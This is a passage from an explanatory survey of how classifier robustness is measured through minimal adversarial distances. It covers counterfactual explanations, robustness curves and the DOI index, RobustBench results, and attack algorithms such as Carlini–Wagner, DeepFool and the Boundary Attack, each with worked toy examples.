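The pictures are only indirect evidence about nearest counterfactuals. Augustin and colleagues limit how much an image can change, then look within that limit for the version that the classifier most confidently assigns to the chosen class. The nearest counterfactual lies where two classes tie, so it would probably show the new class more faintly.

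Still, the result affects how to interpret the average distance. Augustin and colleagues call an image adversarial only if an ideal observer would still put it in the original class, so an image changed until it really resembles another class is not adversarial. For an ordinary image network, the average distance is mostly a distance to misclassified images, but some of an adversarially trained network's counterfactuals may be real or ambiguous changes of class.

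### When an explanation method and an attack find the same point

Practical methods may still reach different answers to the shared problem, because each solves its own approximation of it. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues with two adversarial attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The paper analyses a linear score f(x) = w · x + b, whose sign gives the prediction, and uses it as a local approximation for neural networks.

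Suppose f(x) is negative and the goal is to make it positive. In this linear case, the methods change x by the following amounts:

- DeepFool: −f(x) w / ‖w‖²
- Wachter and colleagues: (s − f(x)) w / (λ + ‖w‖²)
- Carlini–Wagner: c w

Here s is the target score, λ is the weight on the size of the change, and c is the attack's weight on changing the prediction. The Carlini–Wagner formula applies until the input reaches the boundary. All three changes point in the direction of w, at right angles to the boundary, so they can differ only in length. If s = 0 and c = −f(x)/‖w‖², they coincide as λ shrinks towards zero.

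In the running example, the boundary between classes A and B is where f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 equals zero. At the origin, the score is −10 and ‖w‖² is 25, so DeepFool moves the input to (1.2, 1.6), a distance of 2. Carlini–Wagner with c = 0.4 reaches the same point, and Wachter and colleagues' method approaches it as λ falls.

Pawelczyk and colleagues instead report that the methods coincide at λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), which is 25/24 here. Putting that value into the formula above gives a change of length 1.92, which is too short to reach the boundary, so the methods coincide in the limit but not at this value. Pawelczyk and colleagues seem to have dropped a factor of 1/λ in their derivation.

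They also bound how far apart the answers can be when the settings do not match. For the points found by Wachter's method and Carlini–Wagner, the bound is

‖x_W − x_CW‖ ≤ ‖((s − f(x))/λ)(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − cI‖ · ‖w‖,

where I is the identity matrix. The bound for DeepFool replaces c with −f(x)/‖w‖². Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the answers should be more similar for inputs near the boundary, where f(x) is close to s.

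These bounds can be extremely loose. In the example, with λ = 1, s = 0 and c = 0.4, the two points are about 0.08 apart, but the bound is 48. The matrix norm includes directions in which neither method moves the input. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no violations in their experiments, but this is weak evidence of similarity because such a loose bound can hold even when the points are far apart.

Their remaining pair of methods searches a compressed space that a generative model has learned from the data, so that the results resemble real records. C-CHVAE uses this search for explanations, and NAE (natural adversarial example) for attacks. The two methods have identical objectives if they use the same generative model and are both allowed to change every feature. If the generative model stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and the searches succeed at radii r₁ and r₂ in the compressed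 space, their results are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart.

The direct comparisons are more informative. Pawelczyk and colleagues took records about income (Adult), bail (COMPAS) and credit (German Credit), and looked for changes that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. The table gives the average rank correlation between two methods' changes to each feature, for neural networks on two of these data sets. A value of 1 means the features' changes rank in the same order under both methods.

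| Attack | Wachter's method, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | Wachter's method, Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The correlation depends much more on whether both methods use a generative model than on whether their designers wanted to explain predictions or attack the classifier. But Pawelczyk and colleagues count any changed prediction as a successful attack, without checking whether the new prediction is wrong. So their results show that the searches are similar, but do not refute Freiesleben's distinction.

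They also let every feature change, including age, race and gender, to make the comparison fair. Tools for advising people usually hold these features fixed, which can make their counterfactuals very different from an attacker's adversarial examples.

### What constraints do to the distance

CERTIFAI lets a user limit the range of any feature or fix its value. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) describes a plausibility constraint, which requires the estimated density of the target class at the counterfactual to exceed a threshold. Each constraint removes candidates from the search, so the shortest distance to a counterfactual either increases or stays the same.

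In the running example, the nearest point to the origin in another class is (−0.72, 0.96), at a distance of 1.2. If x₁ cannot decrease, as with a person's age, the nearest counterfactual is (0, 1.5), at a distance of 1.5. If x₂ is also fixed, the nearest counterfactual is (3.33, 0), at a distance of 3.33. Together, these constraints almost triple the distance without changing the classifier.

For one person at high predicted risk in Sharma and colleagues' diabetes data, the unconstrained search lowered body mass index (BMI) from 35.3 to 10.1, which they rightly call infeasible. With constraints, the search instead lowered glucose from 115 to 71. (Their text describes this as a drop of 34, but the figures in their table differ by 44.) The correct diagnosis for someone with a BMI of 10.1 is also unclear. If no diagnosis would be correct, the unconstrained counterfactual is not an adversarial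 example in Freiesleben's sense either.

They describe the BMI change as the smaller of the two, which is true in raw units (25.2 against 44). But if glucose varies more than 1.75 times as much as BMI, the glucose change is smaller once each change is divided by its feature's typical spread. In that case, the unconstrained search missed a nearer counterfactual, since it could also have chosen the glucose change. Constraints can help an imperfect search get closer to the true minimum distance, although they cannot reduce that minimum.

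The constrained answer is better advice for a patient, but it can make a robustness score misleading, because an attacker can enter false values in a form. Suppose another loan model gives three points for a pet, and an applicant is three points short. Falsely claiming one more pet is enough, at a distance of 1. A tool that holds the number of pets fixed would instead report a salary rise of €15,000, at a distance of 3. A score based on such counterfactuals measures how much a person would have to change, so it would make this model look three times as hard to fool as it is.

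Sharma and colleagues use the same average for both purposes. They call it the CERScore when it is taken over all inputs, where higher is better, and the "burden" when it is taken over a demographic group, where higher means that members of the group must change more to get a favourable prediction. Calculations of burden should exclude changes that people cannot make, while calculations of robustness should exclude only changes to entries that an attacker cannot falsify. The CERScore depends on which counterfactuals the user's settings allow, so anyone who reports it should also report those settings.

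Research on "robust counterfactuals" usually concerns the stability of the explanation. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) divide this research by what might change: the model, the choice among equally good models, how accurately a person carries out the advice, or the input. A classifier's robustness is the stability of its predictions, which can be stable even when its counterfactuals are not. For a linear classifier with d features, Artelt and colleagues prove that adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to each feature moves the nearest counterfactual by an expected squared distance of d − 1. This holds however far the input is from the boundary, including when the noise is very unlikely to change the prediction.

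## Why should a larger average distance mean a classifier is harder to fool?

Someone who tries to fool a classifier usually has to keep the change small, because a large change costs more or attracts attention. Researchers express this limit as a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. The case for judging a classifier by its average distance to counterfactuals then goes like this:

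1. An attacker with budget ε can change the prediction on x exactly when Δ(x) ≤ ε.
2. A larger Δ(x) therefore forces the attacker to have a larger budget for that input.
3. So a classifier with a larger average Δ(x) is harder to fool.

Sharma and colleagues make the claim about averages when they introduce the CERScore. The two statements about a single input follow from the definition of Δ(x), but they do not imply the claim about averages, because the average distance can rise even while many inputs move closer to the decision boundary.

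### What the argument assumes

Even for a single input, the argument works only if the attacker's budget is measured with the same distance as the score. A CERScore based on 1/SSIM is relevant to an attacker who must keep a picture looking similar, but may be of little use for one who can change a few pixels by any amount. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers under four norms, including ℓ0, which counts the changed features. They ranked the classifiers by an index that amounts to average distance, as shown below. A network trained against ℓ0 attacks came first under ℓ0 but 18th under each of the other norms. Another, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, came first under ℓ∞ but 16th under ℓ2.

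The argument also holds only if the measured distances are minimal. If a search overstates one classifier's distances more than another's, the ranking may be wrong. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that two searches for sparse changes, σ-zero and PGD₀, failed to fool classifiers on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many CIFAR-10 inputs as a stronger combination of attacks did. Scionis and colleagues use 8,500 of their 12,000 queries per image on σ-zero when they measure ℓ0 distances. Their repeated runs and additional searches may close part of that gap, but their quality check can't show whether they do, because it compares the result only with searches from the same pool. Their ℓ0 distances are therefore less trustworthy than their other distances.

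Finally, the inputs in the average must resemble the ones that attackers will alter. A test set is a reasonable choice if attackers have to work with the inputs they are given. But a fraudster with a thousand possible invoices can submit the one closest to the boundary, so the smallest distance matters more than the average.

### The average distance is an area

Let S(ε) be the share of inputs with Δ(x) > ε, that is, the share that an attacker with budget ε can't fool. The average distance is the area under this curve:

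E[Δ(x)] = ∫₀^∞ S(ε) dε.

An attacker with a budget below Δ(x) cannot fool the classifier on input x, so the curve for x has height 1 from 0 to Δ(x), and the area under it is Δ(x). S is the average of these single-input curves, so the area under S is the average distance.

In the running example, the three inputs are at distances 1.2, 1.6 and 2 from the boundary. S is 1 for budgets below 1.2, then 2/3 up to 1.6, then 1/3 up to 2. The area under S is 1.2 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1.6, which is also the average distance.

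Like Δ(x), S ignores the true labels. If misclassified inputs count as having distance zero, the curve shows robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget. It starts at ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as ε grows. If the input at distance 2 is again misclassified, the curve starts at 2/3, drops to 1/3 at a budget of 1.2 and reaches 0 at 1.6. The area under it is 0.93, the same as the average found earlier for this case.

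*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed studying robustness as a function of the budget in this way. One example compares two linear classifiers on the same artificial data. The first averages many weakly informative features, and the second relies on a single feature. The averaging classifier is more accurate on unaltered inputs, but small changes to every feature at once defeat it. The single-feature classifier keeps most of its accuracy for any ℓ∞ budget below 1, so the two curves cross. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) suggests that the familiar trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be the same phenomenon, with each model doing best at a different budget.

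Measuring the minimal distance for each input gives the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget with little extra computation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains how to do this by sorting the distances and moving a threshold through them. An attack designed for a fixed budget must run again for each budget, or search for the smallest successful budget on each input.

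### What small and large averages prove

A small average distance proves that a classifier is weak. Since S never rises, a rectangle of width ε and height S(ε) fits under the curve, so its area can't exceed the average distance. Therefore

S(ε) ≤ E[Δ(x)] / ε.

By Markov's inequality, if the average distance is 0.1, at most 0.1/0.5 = 20% of inputs have a distance above 0.5, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can fool the classifier on at least 80%.

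The inequality also holds when each distance is divided by the length of the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found an average of 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, so an attacker who may change each photograph by 1% of its length can fool the network on at least 81% of them. An imperfect search can only overstate the average, so the true average would guarantee a share at least as high.

A classifier with a larger average distance can still be easier to fool at some attack budgets. Suppose every input of model P is 1.0 from the boundary, while half of model Q's inputs are at 0.1 and the other half at 2.5. Q has the higher average, 1.3 against 1.0, yet an attacker with a budget of 0.5 fools Q on half its inputs and P on none. With a budget of 1.5, the attacker fools P on every input and Q on only half. If we plot the share of inputs the attacker can't fool against the budget, the area under each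 model's curve equals its average distance. The curves cross at a budget of 1.0. P has 0.45 more area below that budget and Q has 0.75 more above it, so Q's average is 0.3 higher.

Knowing the largest possible distance, M, provides some guarantee. Inputs that the attacker can fool with budget ε contribute at most ε each to the average, and the rest contribute at most M each, which gives

S(ε) ≥ (E[Δ(x)] − ε) / (M − ε)

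whenever the average exceeds ε. For Q, with M = 2.5 and ε = 0.5, this guarantees that at least 40% of inputs remain unfooled, and the true share is 50%. The guarantee is nearly worthless for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so two images can be up to 55.4 apart in the ℓ2 norm. An average of 1.5 would then guarantee only that 1.8% of images survive a budget of 0.5. And because a search may overstate the average, even that figure might be too high.

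A classifier that gives every input the same answer has no counterfactuals. Fawzi and colleagues mention such a classifier as an example of robustness without accuracy. Its average distance is infinite even if its errors count as zero distances. With ten equally common classes, its robustness curve stays at 10% at every distance, so the area under the curve is infinite.

If one classifier has a higher average distance than another, its curve must be higher at some budget, because otherwise the area under it could not be larger. The average doesn't show which budget that is. The classifier with the higher average is at least as hard to fool at every budget only if the curves never cross.

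The average distance is the right summary for some attackers. If an attacker wants to fool the classifier on every input, and effort is proportional to the size of the change, then the average distance is proportional to the average effort per input. The average also ranks classifiers correctly if the largest change an attacker can make is equally likely to take any value from zero up to the largest distance in either data set. It is a poor summary if the change must be too small for people to notice, because increasing a distance that is already beyond that limit raises the average without preventing any more attacks.

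### Do the curves of real classifiers cross?

It is not rare for the robustness ranking of classifiers to change with the perturbation budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) compared five CIFAR-10 classifiers at three combinations of norm and budget and got different rankings. The full curves showed that this happened because different classifiers led over different ranges of the budget.

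Scionis and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in July 2026, with 20 CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classifiers, nearly all adversarially trained. They measured robust accuracy at ten budgets with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and ranked the classifiers at each budget. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers changed rank by at least five places across the ten budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet classifiers changed rank by at least two places.

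Some of this movement may matter little in practice. Near the ends of the range, almost all images are still classified correctly or almost none are, so a few of the 1,000 test images can decide a classifier's rank. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of classifiers whose order reversed above the standard budget of 4/255, so most of the changes on ImageNet presumably happen below it. At the standard budget, the two classifiers in that pair have robust accuracies of 54.1% and 45.3%, but their average distances differ by only about 1%.

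### Does an area-based index avoid the problem?

Scionis and colleagues propose to rank classifiers without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any classifier in the pool achieves. These distances define an imaginary best defence, whose curve they call the defence frontier. Their Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is

DOI(f) = area under the robustness curve of f / area under the defence frontier.

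A classifier scores 100% only if its curve matches the frontier everywhere. The estimated distance for each image is the shortest one found by ensembles of attacks.

The area identity implies that the DOI is a classifier's average distance divided by the frontier's average distance, with errors counted as zero. The denominator is the same for every classifier in the pool, so the DOI and the average distance rank these classifiers in the same order on a fixed set of images under one norm.

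The index also has the problem we saw with P and Q. Suppose they are the only classifiers in the pool and are tested on the same images. The frontier distance is 1.0 for half the images and 2.5 for the rest, so the average is 1.75. P's DOI is 1.0/1.75 = 57% and Q's is 1.3/1.75 = 74%, even though Q fails on half its images at a budget of 0.5. The index still involves a choice of budget, because it gives every budget in the range equal weight, including budgets so large that an attacker could replace the picture.

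These are the three highest scores under each norm. C and I mark CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 (DOI, %) | ImageNet (DOI, %) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | C16 (72.2), C9 (64.6), C8 (63.4) | I4 (73.8), I3 (72.6), I9 (68.5) |
| ℓ1 | C8 (81.9), C11 (64.1), C9 (60.0) | I4 (81.6), I9 (74.1), I2 (71.5) |
| ℓ2 | C11 (82.0), C13 (74.2), C8 (73.9) | I4 (86.3), I9 (82.8), I10 (80.6) |
| ℓ∞ | C6 (87.7), C4 (83.8), C19 (83.7) | I9 (83.9), I10 (82.0), I4 (79.5) |

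On CIFAR-10, the top network under each norm was trained against attacks in that norm. On ImageNet, three networks by Singh and colleagues (I4, I9 and I10) rank in the top four under every norm, although they were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Differences as small as the 0.1 points between C4 and C19 mean little with 1,000 images.

Scionis and colleagues also report robust accuracy at the standard budgets, so readers can check how much the DOI leaves out. The next table compares the two measures for seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers under ℓ2.

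| Classifier | Trained against | DOI | Place by DOI | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Place by robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | ℓ2 | 82.0% | 1 | 77.1% | 1 |
| C13 | ℓ2 | 74.2% | 2 | 73.3% | 3 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 73.9% | 3 | 62.2% | 14 |
| C2 | ℓ2 | 70.4% | 4 | 73.4% | 2 |
| C5 | ℓ2 | 63.7% | 5 | 70.4% | 4 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 60.4% | 7 | 58.9% | 15 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 59.5% | 8 | 70.3% | 5 |

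C8 and C9 resemble Q. C8 ranks third by average distance, but 13 of the 20 classifiers are more robust than C8 at the standard budget. C9 has a slightly larger average distance than C19, yet an attacker with a budget of 0.5 fools C9 on 11 more images in every hundred. C19 is therefore the better choice for a buyer worried about changes of that size, but the DOI would rank C9 higher.

Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area averages over the whole range and doesn't show where a classifier is strong, so they advise practitioners to look at the part of the curve that matters for their own use. They also stress that the ranking is stable. In six of eight combinations of norm and data set, the order stayed exactly the same when they raised the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000. This is useful evidence that more searching with the same methods would not change the order much, but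 it doesn't show whether equal weights suit a particular attacker.

A partial remedy is to measure the area only up to a cap, set at the largest budget a realistic attacker might have. This is the same as averaging the smaller of Δ(x) and the cap. With a cap of 1.0, P scores 1.0 and Q scores 0.55, so P leads. Q overtakes P again only if the cap exceeds 1.9. Choosing the cap still requires a judgement about the attacker, but a rough upper limit may be easier to defend than one exact budget.

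### What other single numbers hide

Other common summaries each describe a single point on the same curve. The table gives their values for P and Q, assuming that both classify every unaltered input correctly.

| Summary | On the curve | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | Total area | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Median distance | Budget at which half the inputs are lost | 1.0 | Anywhere from 0.1 to 2.5 |
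| 10th percentile | Budget at which a tenth of the inputs are lost | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Height at that budget | 100% | 50% |

The median is barely affected by a few enormous distances, which can inflate the mean. But it can jump when very few inputs change. If 51% of Q's inputs were at 0.1, its median would be 0.1, but if 49% were, its median would be 2.5. The median also doesn't show how close the weakest inputs are to the boundary, since moving the nearest 49% right up to it would leave the median unchanged.

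A low percentile shows how little change an attacker needs to fool the classifier on its most vulnerable inputs, which is what matters to the fraudster with a thousand invoices. It doesn't show how robust the classifier is on other inputs. It is also uninformative when errors are common and count as zero distance. For example, the 10th percentile is zero for every classifier with less than 90% accuracy, however robust its correct answers are.

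Robust accuracy at a fixed budget is the most practical measure if the budget is realistic, but it doesn't show how the classifier performs at smaller or larger budgets. P's robust accuracy is 100% just below a budget of 1.0 and 0% at 1.0. The standard budgets are also poorly justified. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* found no rigorous justification for the common ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and suggests that researchers chose it by trial and error. One proposed rationale is that no change within the budget should alter the true class, but many other budgets would also meet that condition.

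*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls the mean or median distance the most useful single number for attacks without a fixed budget. The attack's success rate is less useful because it should reach 100% for any classifier if the attacker can make changes of any size. The paper says the most useful way to present the results is a plot of accuracy against distance. Anyone who has computed an average distance already has the data for that plot, so there is little reason to publish the average alone.

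### The leading results on RobustBench

The best-known public ranking, *RobustBench* by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks models by robust accuracy at fixed budgets. It aims to standardise testing because faulty evaluations often make classifiers look more robust than they are. Its leaderboards test every model with AutoAttack and lower a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack.

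In April 2026, the highest robust accuracy under ℓ∞ on RobustBench was 73.71% for CIFAR-10 and 42.66% for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaders on the other two leaderboards by AutoAttack score as of July 2026.

| Data set | Norm and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Leading robust accuracy | Basis | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
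| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Best known attack | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | Best known attack | April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | AutoAttack | July 2026 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | AutoAttack | July 2026 |

These leaders are not new. Bunzel notes that the most recent model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

The scores for ℓ2 and ImageNet are probably too high. Both belong to models that use MeanSparse, a modification that researchers add to a network after training. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, adding it to the network that now leads with 73.71% raised the score to 75.28% against AutoAttack. A stronger attack, adapted to MeanSparse, then lowered the score to 73.10%, 0.6 points below that of the unmodified network. On CIFAR-100, a similar attack lowered the MeanSparse score from 44.78% to 42.25%. A comparable drop on ImageNet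 would leave the leader at about 60%.

The rectangle argument turns these scores into rough lower bounds on average distance. If 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images really are still classified correctly after every change of up to 8/255, then the average ℓ∞ distance is at least 0.7371 × 8/255, or about 5.9/255, counting misclassified images as distance zero. The true average could be much larger, because the leaderboard does not show how much farther than 8/255 the correctly classified images are from the boundary.

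## How are the nearest counterfactuals found?

A search for the nearest counterfactual may return one that is further away, so the distance it gives is only an upper bound on Δ(x). A weak search can therefore make a fragile classifier look robust. Suppose one classifier's inputs are 1.0 from the boundary but the search gives 1.5, while another's are 1.2 away and the search gives 1.3. The first classifier will wrongly seem more robust.

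### Putting a price on distance

Optimisation algorithms struggle with the requirement that the class must change, because a small step usually has no effect on the predicted class. Szegedy and colleagues replace the requirement with a loss that falls gradually as the network becomes more confident in the target class:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, target), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

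The weight c sets how strongly distance is penalized. The method solves the problem for one value of c, checks whether the result is in the target class, and then tries another value.

This case uses only classes A and B from the running example and ignores the limits on pixel values. The loss is the negative logarithm of B's probability. The origin is in class A, at a distance of 2 from class B.

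| c | Distance moved | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.44 | In class B |
| 1 | 2.28 | In class B |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | On the boundary |
| 3 | 1.92 | Still in class A |

The shortest successful change comes from the largest c that still works. (Szegedy and colleagues write that they look for the minimum c, which seems to be a slip, since c multiplies the distance.)

According to Szegedy and colleagues, this method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where a search can get stuck). The loss is convex for a linear classifier but not for a deep network. In their comparison on handwritten digits, a linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers had similar average distortions. But the linear classifier's figure should be close to the true minimum, while the network's is only an upper limit, so the network may be considerably easier to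 fool than the linear classifier.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use a different loss:

minimise ‖r‖² + c · max(0, highest other logit − target logit).

Here c multiplies the loss, so the search looks for a small c. The loss is zero as soon as the target class has the highest score, so going further brings no benefit. In the example with A and B, any c of at least 0.8 gives a distance of exactly 2. (The value of 0.4 in the earlier comparison of methods comes from a formula that absorbs a factor of two into c.)

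When c is large, the first steps of the search on a neural network follow whichever direction reduces the loss fastest, largely regardless of distance, and may reach a part of the boundary far from the original input. Carlini and Wagner therefore run 20 rounds of binary search over c, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. The software paper *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes the loop. Each round solves the problem for one c, keeps the result if it succeeds and is closer than the best so far, and then adjusts c.

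Carlini and Wagner keep each pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searching over w. They also start the search from several random points near the original image, because a single run can get stuck.

The measured distance depends heavily on the choice of loss. Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses on 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen target class. The average distance was 4.35 with cross-entropy, the kind of loss most often suggested in earlier work, and 3.47 with the gap between logits. Both searches succeeded on every image, so the one using cross-entropy overstated the average by at least 25%. They attribute this to the target's logit rising almost steadily on the way to an adversarial example, while its probability barely changes at first and then rises sharply, so that no single c balances a loss based on probabilities against distance for the whole search.

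### What to do when a search fails

A search that fails on some inputs can distort the average in either direction. Another of Carlini and Wagner's losses used the gap between probabilities instead of logits. They compared the two on the hardest target class for each image:

| Loss | Average distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between probabilities | 2.93 | 18% |
| Gap between logits | 6.03 | 100% |

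The weaker search has a much shorter average distance, but that average covers only the images on which it succeeded, which were presumably the easy ones. Leaving out failures can therefore make the average distance too low, even though a search can't understate the distance for a single input.

Recording failures as zero would be worse. The library's pseudo-code initially sets the best result to the unaltered image. If every round fails, that image remains the best result, and its distance from the original is zero.

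In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) add random noise to the image when the search fails, and repeat until it succeeds. This gives every input a distance, as long as it is measured from the original image rather than the noisy copy. That distance may still be far from minimal, so anyone who reports an average should also report how many inputs needed added noise.

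### DeepFool

DeepFool has no weight to tune. It applies the exact formula for linear classifiers to a local approximation of the network:

1. For each rival class k, compute the predicted class's lead and the gradient difference g_k = ∇f_k − ∇f_i, where i is the original class.
2. Estimate the distance to each rival as its lead divided by ‖g_k‖.
3. Move to the nearest estimated boundary, with a step of (lead / ‖g_k‖²) g_k.
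4. If the prediction has not changed, repeat from the new point.

At the end, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to push the input just past the boundary. In the three-class example, where the scores are linear, a single step reaches the nearest boundary point.

With only two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Suppose the score is

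f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 4,

and its sign gives the class, so the boundary is a circle of radius 2. At (1, 0) the score is −3 and the gradient is (2, 0), so DeepFool takes a step of length 3/2 = 1.5. It arrives at (2.5, 0), where the score is 2.25. The class has changed, so the search stops. The nearest boundary point is (2, 0), at a distance of 1, so DeepFool overstates the distance by 50%. (The extra 2% makes it 1.53.)

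A simple repair is to bisect the line between the original point and the result, which here finds (2, 0). This finds the nearest boundary point only if the direction is right. If the score is instead x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, the boundary is an ellipse. DeepFool takes the same step from (1, 0), and bisection again gives a distance of 1, but the nearest boundary point is about (1.33, 0.75), which is 0.82 away. DeepFool misses it because the gradient at (1, 0) points exactly along the x₁ axis. A penalised search that starts slightly off that axis can reach it, which shows why random starting points help.

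In 2015 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with Szegedy and colleagues' penalised search and the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount ε, in the direction that increases the network's loss. The table gives average distances relative to the length of the image.

| Network and data | DeepFool | Penalised search | Fast gradient sign |
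|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | Not tested | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | Not tested | 0.047 |

DeepFool found slightly shorter changes than the penalised search and was much faster. For Network in Network, it took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with more than 50 for the penalised search. The choice of search can also change how classifiers rank. On ImageNet, CaffeNet is more robust than GoogLeNet when measured with DeepFool, but less robust when measured with the fast gradient sign method.

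The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two methods. For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest ε that fooled it on 90% of the images, though most images would have needed less. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, instead look for the smallest successful ε for each image. On three ImageNet networks, their median distances for the fast gradient method are 2.3 to 4.3 times those for DeepFool. The ratios in the 2015 table are 13 for CaffeNet and 25 for GoogLeNet. The two papers test different networks, and the 2015 table reports means rather than medians, but much of the 25-fold gap probably came from using a single ε for all images. This may also have contributed to the reversed ranking, because an ε chosen to fool 90% of images depends mostly on the resistant ones.

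Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained four of the networks on adversarial examples for five more passes through the data. Training on DeepFool's examples raised robustness by about 50% for the digit networks and 40% for Network in Network, but training on examples from the fast gradient sign method sometimes lowered it. They suspected that the fast gradient sign method changed the images too much. To test this, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's changes before training, which also reduced robustness. A large enough change makes a picture of a 1 start to look like a 7. The gains are less certain than they seem, because the researchers used DeepFool both to make the training examples and to measure the improvement.

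Another test used the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool to measure the robustness of Network in Network as it was trained more gently on fast-gradient examples. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the improvement and missed an initial decline in robustness that DeepFool detected.

### Adjusting the limit during the search

The Carlini–Wagner attack repeats a long optimisation for each value of c. Newer minimum-norm attacks avoid this by adjusting the permitted distance as they run. Scionis and colleagues describe one of them, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), which stores the shortest successful change found so far. After a success, FMN reduces the permitted distance towards the length of that change, and after a failure it increases the permitted distance again.

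The paper's own method, APGD_min, applies the same idea to Auto-PGD, an attack designed for a fixed perturbation limit. APGD_min sets the first limit using the local linear formula, then adjusts it by smaller and smaller amounts.

For the circle, the first limit would be 1.5. If the limit shrank by a tenth after each success, it would fall to 1.35, 1.22, 1.09 and then 0.98. No point within 0.98 of (1, 0) is in the other class, so the next attempt would fail and the limit would rise to 1.08. With ever smaller adjustments, the limit would settle near the true distance of 1.

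Scionis and colleagues allow each run 500 steps. They count each forward or backward pass through the network as a query, so a run uses up to 1,000 queries. Carlini and Wagner's 20 rounds of 10,000 steps would use about 400,000 queries by the same count.

### When gradients mislead

All the methods so far depend on gradients. A classifier can have useless gradients even if its decision boundary is very close to the input, which researchers call gradient masking. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) lists several causes, including operations with no gradient, random operations inside the model, and gradients that shrink to almost zero.

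The running example shows the last of these. Multiplying all three scores by 100 makes them 0, −1,000 and −1,200 at the origin. The boundaries and distances don't change, but the probability of A is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1 and rounds the gradients of all three probabilities to zero. A search that follows these gradients never leaves the origin. DeepFool uses the scores instead of the probabilities, so it still gets distances of 1,000/500 = 2 for B and 1,200/1,000 = 1.2 for C.

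Something similar happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then fooled distilled networks on 100% of images. They also point out that the defence's designers had modified one of their test attacks to use probabilities instead of logits. Wiyatno and colleagues report that several defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 also relied on gradient masking, and that researchers showed how to get around them soon after the acceptance decisions.

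Gradient masking is a bigger problem for ranking classifiers than a search that overstates every distance by the same proportion, because masking affects only some classifiers.

### Searching with predictions alone

A search that uses only predicted classes does not depend on gradients at all. The best-known early example is the Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in December 2017. It begins far away and works inwards. The starting point is an image of random pixels that the classifier puts in a different class from the original. (A targeted search starts from any image in the target class.)

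In each round, the attack first takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original the same. If the image is still in the other class, the attack takes a small step towards the original and keeps the result if the class is still different. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half the sideways steps should succeed, so the attack shortens them if far fewer do. It also shortens the inward steps when they fail too often, and stops when they have shrunk almost to zero.

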